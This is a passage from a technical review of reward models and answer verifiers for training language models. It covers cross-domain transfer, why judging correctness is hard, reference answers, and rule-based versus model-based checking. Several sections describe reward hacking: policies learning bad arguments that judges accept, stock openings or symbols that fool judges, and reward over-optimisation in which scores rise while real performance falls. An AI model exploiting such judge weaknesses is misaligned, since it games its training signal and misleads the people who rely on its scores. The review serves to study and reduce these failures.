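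The starting model had already been trained on a lot of maths, so training on physics may have added little. This does not explain the poor result from history. Before any of this training, LlamaPRM800K already gained about 1 point across all subjects, at least in Zeng and colleagues' test. Relative to that starting point, training on history added almost nothing and training on psychology added roughly 2.5 points. Some transfer between these subjects does seem real, but it can't be attributed to the coherence labels because there is no matching grid of results for ordinary correctness labels.

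### Code and maths data that helped with chat

The most striking positive result is in code. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model on 52,574 pairs of programs, with one program in each pair passing every test for a problem and the other failing at least one. They added some pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem, then evaluated the model on RM-Bench.

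| Size | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 | 92.8 → 91.7 | 82.3 → 83.2 | 54.5 → 61.5 |
| 4B | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 85.0 → 86.5 | 64.4 → 69.2 |
| 8B | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 | 91.8 → 92.5 | 85.5 → 87.9 | 67.0 → 71.8 |

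*RM-Bench accuracy in per cent, before and after training on code pairs. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.*

The paper describes CodeScaler as trained only on code, but this applies only to the new training data. The 8B version started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong general reward model that also serves as the baseline. Nearly all of CodeScaler's 83.0% on chat is therefore skill it already had, and the 2.4-point rise over the baseline is what it gained from training on code. The experiment measures what code adds to a judge that has already learned from general preferences, not what a judge would learn from code alone.

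AceCodeRM-7B, another team's code-specific reward model, offers a rough comparison with a less general judge. It scores 66.7% on chat, 65.3% on maths and 66.9% on code, all well below CodeScaler, but 89.9% on safety. It could hardly have learned which requests to refuse from pairs of programs, so much of its safety score probably comes from the language model it was built on.

In the CodeScaler table, maths accuracy rose more than code accuracy at all three model sizes, and the gains were concentrated in the hard comparisons. Both results would be odd if the model had only become a better judge of programs. At 1.7B, accuracy rose 7 points on the hard comparisons and fell about 1 point on the easy ones, where the better answer also looks better. The code pairs probably taught the model to give less weight to presentation. Both programs in a typical pair came from the same language model, and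 only the tests decided which was better, so polish was a poor guide. The larger models also improved by 1.5 and 2.4 points on the normal comparisons, where the styles match, so giving less weight to presentation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek found a similar pattern when they retrained their generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, without the preference data they had made from the MATH problems. They compared the retrained model with the original on RewardBench, whose "Chat Hard" section consists largely of trick pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive.

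| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, all data | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| 27B, no MATH data | 96.1 | 70.4 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| 16B, all data | 90.8 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| 16B, no MATH data | 95.0 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 74.3 |

*RewardBench accuracy in per cent.*

Without the maths data, the 27B model scored 7.9 points lower on Chat Hard but only 1.3 points lower on reasoning, the category that contains the maths and code. It scored 2 points higher on ordinary chat. The 16B model scored 10.9 points lower on Chat Hard and 4.2 points higher on ordinary chat.

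Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalises beyond its training data, but the experiment doesn't fully support this because the remaining data included plenty of general preferences. Removing one source also changes more than the subject matter. The MATH labels came from checking final answers, so they were probably cleaner than the rest; the team had to relabel part of another source because of its poor quality. The examples that taught the model to mark a single answer right or wrong came only from verifiable questions, so removing MATH may have removed many of those too. Replacing the maths with an equal number of equally reliable labels from another domain would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

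There is less evidence on whether a reward model trained in one domain helps to train policies in another. *ReCode* (2025) trained a maths policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward model built to judge reasoning on coding tasks. The policy scored 7.4% higher on maths tests, in relative terms, than it did after reinforcement learning without rewards for the reasoning process. So a code judge can be useful in maths training, though the experiment did not compare it with a judge trained on maths. The CodeScaler and DeepSeek results cover only benchmark accuracy, and neither team trained a chat policy as part of its comparison.

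### Why the results might differ

The maths models that failed on law learned from labels on individual steps, whereas CodeScaler and DeepSeek-GRM learned from judgements of whole answers. Step labels may teach something narrower, an idea that Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) partly tested in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained pairs of reward models on the same mixture of chat, maths and code, with step labels for the maths in one and only final labels in the other. On maths problems, the model with step labels was consistently better at picking the best of 64 answers. On science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), the result depended on model size. Step labels improved programming results and worsened science results at 9 billion parameters, but worsened programming and improved science at 32 billion.

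In Hou and colleagues' results, step labels gave an advantage only in maths but did no consistent harm elsewhere. This narrower reading fits the results better than their conclusion that process reward models struggle to generalise. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), process reward models trained on maths chose programs about as well as those trained on code, which is also evidence against blaming step labels. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), covered in a later section, compares four types of verifier across 14 domains.

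There is direct evidence that the starting model matters. Zeng and colleagues trained another version of VersaPRM on the same multi-subject data, starting from a Qwen model specialised in maths, and it did worse than the Llama version. They suggest that the Qwen model lacked general knowledge. Their results for models trained only on maths data fit this explanation. The Qwen version gains more in maths, while the Llama version gains about twice as much in the subjects furthest from maths (0.9 points against 0.4). But 0.9 points is very little, so training on maths transfers poorly even with a broader starting model. CodeScaler's starting model had a different advantage, because it had already learned to judge chat responses.

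The evidence that transfer depends on the distance between domains is mixed. Training on maths helps with code and physics but not philosophy, as distance would predict. But LlamaPRM800K gained less in engineering and computer science than in law or health, though the differences are no more than about one question. In the *ContextPRM* grid, psychology and philosophy were the most useful subjects to train on, and neither is close to most of the others. CodeScaler also improved on chat, which seems far from programming. Nobody has varied the distance while holding the starting model, the labels and the amount of data fixed. The *ContextPRM* grid comes closest, but its starting model had already been trained on a lot of maths.

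The explanation that fits the most results is that training on correctness makes a reward model rely less on appearances, and that this helps only where appearances mislead and the model already has enough knowledge to judge the content. Chat Hard and the hard comparisons in RM-Bench consist of such cases. The MMLU-Pro solutions are different because one language model wrote them all in the same format. Choosing between two of its answers to a law question mostly requires knowledge of the law, which maths training cannot supply. The explanation would also account for the small losses on easy chat comparisons, where the better-looking answer is usually the better one.

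Some indirect evidence suggests that reward models in different domains share such weaknesses. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method for stopping process reward models from favouring long steps. Its developers designed the method for maths, but when they applied it to VersaPRM, accuracy also improved in other subjects, including economics, biology and philosophy. But code training does not remove the preference for length. Zhu and colleagues found that the wrong programs CodeScaler ranked first were 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first.

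The account remains untested. If it is right, CodeScaler should be little better than its starting model at choosing among the law solutions, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two on that task.

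## Why is correctness hard for a learned reward model to judge?

A reward model unaffected by formatting or length would still have to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have offered four main explanations of why this is hard. Judging an answer may require solving the problem. Reward models may rely on surface cues that change between domains. Preference labels may reflect style and tone as well as truth. A policy in training may produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. All four explanations could be true, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

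### Does judging an answer require solving the problem?

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had several language models answer questions from PPE and choose between a right and a wrong answer to each one. Models that answered more questions correctly also judged more accurately. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, all the models judged with about 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that a model's ability to solve a question limits how well it can judge answers to it, because a model that mainly preferred long or polished answers would have gained much less.

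However, models also misjudged answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves, picking the wrong answer in roughly 15% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the failure rate was 33.7% on MATH and 44.5% on GPQA. GPQA is multiple-choice, so some of the model's correct answers there were lucky guesses, but luck explains little on MATH. Sun and colleagues traced the failures to models solving problems worse while judging than when asked only for a solution. They then trained a judge to write its own solution first, giving half of the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. This narrowed the gap more than twice as much as rewarding the verdict alone. Some of the errors therefore occur because a judge doesn't use an ability it has.

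*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the right answers, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare solutions, so a judge that made a mistake in its own solution would reject a right answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, so the rest must have some other cause.

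The link between solving and judging also depended on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard maths problems it levelled off at around 65% (chance is 50%), and in the other two domains stronger solvers judged hard problems no better than weak ones. The models tested were GPT-4o and open models released up to early 2025. Current models can solve many of these problems, so the 65% limit is probably out of date.

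A judge can sometimes check an answer without being able to find one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route only requires confirming that no point repeats and that a link joins each point to the next. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes. The models picked the valid route in at least 98% of new pairs. One type could also generate text, but it never produced a valid route.

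A reward model can judge an answer without solving the task only if the task has a short check, and many tasks don't. To confirm that the primes below 20 add up to 77, for example, it has to add them up.

### The same judge on easy and hard problems

Difficulty matters even if a judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a policy makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, of which 10 are right. The judge accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. On an easier problem, where 50 attempts are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so only a tenth are wrong. In general,

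right : wrong among accepted answers = (right : wrong among all answers) × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The last factor is 9 for this judge, which turns odds of 1:9 into 1:1 and odds of 1:1 into 9:1. The share of right answers rises by 40 percentage points in both cases, from 10% to 50% on the hard problem and from 50% to 90% on the easier one, but an accepted answer to the hard problem is still wrong half the time.

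*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, collects measured error rates for real judges. The table shows the same calculation for two of these judges.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right, if 10% of attempts are right | Accepted answers that are right, if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
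| A general language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 22% | 71% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 77% | 97% |

AceMath-7B-RM is the stricter model. It rejects nearly 40% of right answers, but on hard problems its judgments are far more reliable than the general model's. However, the wrong answers it judged were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to detect.

Pairwise accuracy hides this effect. If the judge in the worked example compares one right answer with one wrong one, with ties broken at random, it picks the right answer 90% of the time, whether the policy solves the problem in 10% of attempts or in 50%. A benchmark made of such pairs therefore cannot show how many wrong answers the judge will accept in use.

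In reinforcement learning, a judge that accepts a particular bad argument once will probably accept it again, so the policy can learn to repeat it. On the hard problem, the policy produces nine wrong answers for every right one, which gives it many chances to find such an argument. Random mistakes would do limited harm, because right answers would still earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, and training would favour the right ones.

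### Surface cues and the implicit reward model

The implicit reward model study offers the most detailed account of how a reward model comes to depend on surface cues. Razin and colleagues compare two types. An explicit reward model is the ordinary scalar kind. An implicit reward model has no added scoring layer, and its score comes from the probability that a language model gives to the answer:

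score = β × ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model)

where β is a fixed positive number. Both types can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss, but earlier work had found that implicit models tend to rank answers less accurately.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise right answers without learning to generate them. This refutes one suggested explanation, that the model must learn both because raising an answer's score means raising its probability, and so should do badly wherever generating is harder than verifying. The score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a right answer's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, the score rises by β × ln 3, but the model will still almost never write that answer. To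 score right answers above wrong ones by a margin δ, a model need not raise the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, the implicit model never generated a valid route but scored 99.3% on new pairs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%.

Their own explanation starts from what happens to the score of a new answer when the model trains on one preference pair. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

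h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network after it has read the prompt and the answer. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state lines up better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the hidden state, and hidden states reflect meaning to some extent. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the answers share the same tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads and writes. If they don't, training can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

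This derivation assumes that the hidden states stay fixed during training. If we also assume that every training answer is one token long, training does not change the difference in score between two tokens that never appear as training answers, because each token has its own row of output weights. An implicit model therefore stays at 50% accuracy on such tokens, however long it trains. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if their hidden states are suitably arranged.

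A small experiment without these assumptions gave an even more extreme result. Four small language models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over answers that disagreed. The researchers then tested them on rewordings such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

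Razin and colleagues also trained both types on real data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat preferences from UltraFeedback and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH.

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
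| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

*Average pairwise accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 50.*

As the theory predicts, the chat-trained explicit models did better on paraphrases and translations. But sensitivity to exact wording can hardly explain why ordinary scalar models fail in a new domain, since the implicit models are more sensitive to wording and often transfer better. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the chat-trained explicit models scored close to chance, while the implicit ones scored 73.7%. The implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage open.

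The 98.8% score on RewardBench maths also looks too high, because it is far above GPT-4o's score as a judge on the same subset. The explicit models probably learned some feature of presentation that distinguishes correct solutions in both datasets. A hidden state can represent a solution's style as well as its meaning, so a reward model may stay accurate when the wording changes and still be relying on style.

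Much cruder cues can also fool generative judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening to a piece of reasoning was often enough for a judge to accept a wrong answer. The average acceptance rate for such answers was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In another set of tests, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output only a score were robust.

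### What preference labels teach

A preference label records which answer someone chose, but not why. One labeller may choose an answer for its kind tone and another for its accuracy, and the reward model receives the same label from both. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be friendlier, longer and more accurate, the model can fit the labels by learning any of these qualities, and nothing in the labels favours accuracy over the other two.

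The problem remains when language models supply the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, describes work by Feuer and colleagues in which such judges weighted quality criteria very unevenly and scored them inconsistently.

The results in the table above fit this explanation. The explicit models trained on chat preferences predicted new chat preferences fairly well, but the training barely helped with RewardBench's maths. Those trained on maths correctness scored slightly below chance on chat preferences. The two kinds of label seem to have taught unrelated skills.

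But the two datasets also differ in subject, source and size, so the comparison doesn't show that the labels were responsible. A cleaner experiment would label the same prompts and answers twice, once for overall preference and once for truth, and train a reward model on each set of labels. Without such an experiment, the argument that mixed labels cause errors about correctness rests more on logic than on measurement.

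### Can a scalar model detect correctness without reasoning?

DeepSeek's scalar reward model beat its generative one on every category of verifiable question in PPE. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because scalar models capture hidden features of the questions and answers, while generative models need stronger reasoning to examine an answer thoroughly. They did not test this explanation.

Probing experiments indirectly test whether a reward model could judge correctness. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict something from a network's hidden states. A scalar reward model's final layer works in much the same way, although reward training normally adjusts the rest of the network too. If a probe can predict correctness from hidden states, a scalar reward model could in principle do so as well.

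*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether a language model with 0.6 billion parameters could judge if conclusions were valid. The model answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials, and half of the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states got 89.8% right on the same trials, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) similarly found that, on MATH problems, a reasoning model's hidden states predicted whether its next intermediate answer would be correct, before the model had written that answer.

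The evidence is less favourable for code, where DeepSeek's scalar model had its largest lead. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared six ways of predicting whether a program is correct without running it, most of them based on hidden states. They trained the predictors on one programming benchmark and tested them on another. The predictors transferred fairly well, but largely by recognising problems on which the code-writing model tends to fail. Their ability to rank programs written for the same problem was limited.

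Suppose nearly all the programs for one problem are right and nearly all those for another are wrong. A predictor that scored every program for the first problem high and every program for the second low would look very accurate overall, but it couldn't choose between two programs for the same problem, which is what PPE tests. Recognising hard problems therefore can't explain the scalar model's lead. Its scores must depend on something that differs between two answers to the same question, which could be correctness or a surface cue.

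*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in a model's reasoning could separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, although across questions they added little information beyond question difficulty. How well a probe predicts correctness may also depend on the domain. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes predicted success on trivia questions better than chance but did worse on maths.

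Having to produce a word instead of a number does not seem to be what holds generative models back. Razin and colleagues trained a version that answers "yes" or "no" without reasoning and uses the probability of "yes" as its score. After chat training, it came within 4 points of the scalar model on all seven tests. If the conjecture is right, the loss must come from the written critique, when a faulty argument leads the model to a verdict its hidden states alone would not have supported.

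Scalar models aren't always more accurate than generative ones, either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites two studies that built both types from the same starting model and found the generative one more accurate on several reasoning tasks. When the reward models chose among 16 solutions to GSM8K problems, the generative one was right 93.4% of the time and the scalar one about 91.0%. DeepSeek's conjecture is therefore plausible for its own models but doesn't hold in general, and none of these probing experiments examined DeepSeek's models.

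### When the policy changes

Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so a reward model's training data can't cover everything a changing policy might produce. They add that even small changes in wording can noticeably affect the model's score.

A better policy may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues, caught 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model often contradicted itself, while the stronger one tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. If half of the stronger model's answers were right, keeping only those the judge accepted would raise that share to just 55%, even if the judge accepted every right answer. Zhou and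 colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so this is indirect evidence of what happens as a policy improves.

The best-known result of training against a fixed reward model is over-optimisation. The policy's score keeps rising while its real performance first improves and then gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it and then trained policies on the imitations. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

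R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance between the policy and its starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the one in the implicit reward. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 2 and β were 1, for example, it would peak at d = 2.7, a KL of about 7.4, and would be back at its starting level at a KL of about 55.

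Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting model can limit the drift, but in these experiments it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL.

If α and β in the formula differ between domains, a policy trained on several of them could pass its peak in code while still improving in chat.

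Methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

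Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show why random errors alone would not produce a decline. Suppose that true quality G and the judge's score P both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise unrelated to P. Picking the answer with the highest P tells us nothing about its Z, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times its expected score. With 16 answers, a perfect judge's choice would be about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would get half of that. More answers always help, though less than they would with a perfect judge. For quality to fall, the judge has to be wrong in a systematic way about the answers it scores highest.

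In one experiment, a learned judge chose among short programs made of four arithmetic operations. It counted which operations appeared but did not run the programs. The quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 out of 1 at 2,048. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger and more varied set of programs, the quality of the learned judge's choices levelled off instead of falling, so a decline is not inevitable. When language models judged ordinary Python programs, a weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one remained significantly more reliable.

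Reinforcement learning produced a much larger failure. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy with GRPO on a fixed reward model's scores, the scores rose while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. Retraining the reward model during policy training, with fresh test results for 10% of the answers, kept the measured reward six times as high as with the fixed model. Labels from a language model worked less well than the same number of test results. This is a serious limitation for open-ended tasks, where nobody can check an answer by running it.

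## How much does a reference answer help?

Many questions have a known correct answer. A developer can include this reference answer in the judge's prompt, along with the question and the policy's answer. The judge then only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, rather than solve the problem itself.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example in *General-Reasoner* of calculating the work needed to push a 1 kg box one metre across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Without a reference, a judge has to work out the frictional force and multiply it by the distance. With the reference "4.9 J", a judge that reads the answer "4.9 N·m" needs to know only that a newton metre of work is a joule. Comparing the two answers still takes some knowledge of physics, but much less than solving the problem.

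### The same judge with and without the answer

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested how much a reference answer helps their generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. They ran it on PPE Correctness twice, the second time with the correct answer to each question in the prompt.

| Pairs | Without reference | With reference | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 98.2 | 95% |
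| MATH | 68.8 | 97.5 | 92% |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 99.8 | more than 99% |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 50.1 | 86.6 | 73% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 59.8 | 75.9 | 40% |
| **Average** | 59.8 | 91.6 | 79% |

*Pairwise accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 50.*

Given a reference answer, the model went from slightly better than guessing to almost no mistakes on GPQA's hard science questions, with the same weights and the same pairs. It could evidently already read the answers, compare them and turn its conclusion into a score, but it mostly lacked the correct answer. Extra judging was a poor substitute for the reference. Adding up 32 sampled judgements raised the average only to 60.4%, and using a second model to pick out the better judgements raised it to 65.2% at most.

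The reference helped less with code and least with instructions, probably because those tasks have many correct answers. A correct program may look nothing like the reference program, and running it would be a better test than comparing the two. If an instruction forbids the letter "u", the judge still has to check the answer for that letter, whatever the reference looks like.

The comparison in this test is easy because one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. The judge only has to pick the one that better matches the reference. In reinforcement learning, a verifier usually has to accept or reject each answer on its own.

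*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder task on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer that the judge sees separately. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% with the reference and 78.9% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% and 62.1%. These gains are smaller than DeepSeek's, partly because the models did better without a reference. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 44% either way, so a model can be too weak to use a reference.

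A reference answer can help a model more than much greater size and specialised training. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model built for maths, scored 78.0% on the same material without references, even though it had the easier task of choosing between the two answers. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a fortieth of the size, scored slightly higher with references.

### Should a program or a model do the comparing?

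A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. Math-Verify, a widely used one, can match 1/2 with 0.5. A model-based verifier is a language model that compares the two answers and decides whether they match.

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at least 99% of the maths answers they accept are correct. The verifiers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in maths, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of these mistaken rejections were language, formatting and notation.

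Model-based verifiers usually err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, where answers are short and tidy, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The general language model in the last section's table of judges rejected more of the right answers and accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

The accuracy of rule-based checking also depends on the verifier's settings. In *Checking the Checkers*, four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

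The case for checking answers with a model rather than a rule is strongest where answers are longer and more varied. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the maths problems in its exam data, and 45.4% of its questions from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Reference answers in its maths tests averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH.

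Even a perfect algebra program would not settle every comparison, because whether two answers count as the same depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are different answers to a problem that asks for an exact value, but they may be equally good in an applied problem that expects rounding.

### Training a verifier for many subjects

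Su and colleagues wanted a model-based verifier small enough to use throughout training. Their data came from Chinese school maths and from college exams in at least 48 subjects. The college questions were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so the policy had to write an answer.

The researchers first trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40,000 of the questions. It generated four answers to each, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared every answer with the reference. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the resulting 160,000 judgements, none of which required human labelling. Because the policy was changing during training, its answers included the kinds of formatting problems that occur in practice.

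The resulting verifier reads the question, the last line of the policy's answer and the reference, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, with no written reasoning. The simplest reward is that digit. Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward based on the verifier's confidence:

reward = P(1) if the verifier outputs 1, and 1 − P(0) if it outputs 0

Here P is the probability that the verifier gives to each digit. For instance, if it outputs 0 with probability 0.7, the answer earns 0.3 instead of nothing. Almost all the probability normally falls on the two digits, so the soft reward is close to the verifier's estimated probability that the answer is correct.

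The researchers then trained new policies from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions from each collection. These are the results with RLOO, one of three reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried.

| Source of reward | Maths | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule, 0 or 1 | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 0 or 1 | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, soft | 62.4 | 30.6 |
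| Trained 7B verifier, 0 or 1 | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 62.9 | 30.0 |

*Policy accuracy in per cent.*

The small verifier did about as well as the large model that taught it. Soft rewards made little difference in maths. Across many subjects, they helped by about 2 points with one algorithm and 4 with another, but not at all with the third. They may help when it is unclear whether an answer matches the reference.

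The comparison with rules is less informative than it looks because the rule only checked whether the reference text appeared in the answer, a crude test when references run to dozens of words. A better rule would probably have narrowed the gap. The gap grew with 100,000 training questions, as the rule-trained policy fell to 51.7% in maths and 16.9% across subjects, while the policy trained with the 7B verifier reached 65.0% and 35.0%.

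The results are also somewhat circular, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was used both to train the verifier and to grade the final policies. A policy could score higher by learning which answers that model accepts. Su and colleagues compared its grades with GPT-4o's and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but two language models can make the same mistakes.

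The researchers tested the verifier out of domain on two other question collections, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct. Policies trained with the 7B verifier scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule. Each policy had trained on 30,000 questions from the collection it was tested on, so only the verifier was outside its domain. This is encouraging evidence for the kind of transfer that matters in a reward model. Transfer should be easier with a reference, which supplies much of the subject knowledge that the verifier lacks. But the experiment didn't include a verifier trained on the new collections, so it doesn't show how much the change of domain reduced accuracy.

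Ma and colleagues built an even smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, for General-Reasoner, their family of reasoning models. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained it on answers written by Google's Gemini 2.0, along with Gemini's verdicts on whether each answer matched the reference. Unlike Su and colleagues' verifier, this one writes some reasoning before giving a verdict of true or false.

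Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the small verifier accepted 78.7% and Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. Math-Verify did worst on lists and free text, and the gap was wider in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the answers were multiple-choice. Because the sample contains only answers that Gemini judged correct, a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the test cannot measure how often the small verifier accepts wrong answers.

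Its effect on a policy was much smaller. After 120 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the new verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.1% for one trained with Math-Verify. The policy trained with the new verifier also led by 1.5 points on GPQA, which is about three questions. It led by 0.4 points on both SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines, and a set of maths tests.

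Other experiments have found similarly small gains. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A policy trained with a rule-based checker like Math-Verify can still learn from the questions the checker handles well, and it can learn to write answers in the form the checker expects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check.

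### Where verifiers make mistakes

Two unrelated benchmarks are called VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues' benchmark, introduced above, compares types of answer, while a later one from Ant Group and several Chinese universities compares subjects.

Yan and colleagues divided their questions equally among those with numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and free text as answers. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numbers and 96.8% on multiple choice, but about 90% on expressions and on free text. Within those groups, it scored 78.1% on equations, 84.6% on algebraic formulas and 87.1% on answers with several values. Judges often rejected a correct expression because the policy had not simplified it, or correct values because they were in a different order from the reference.

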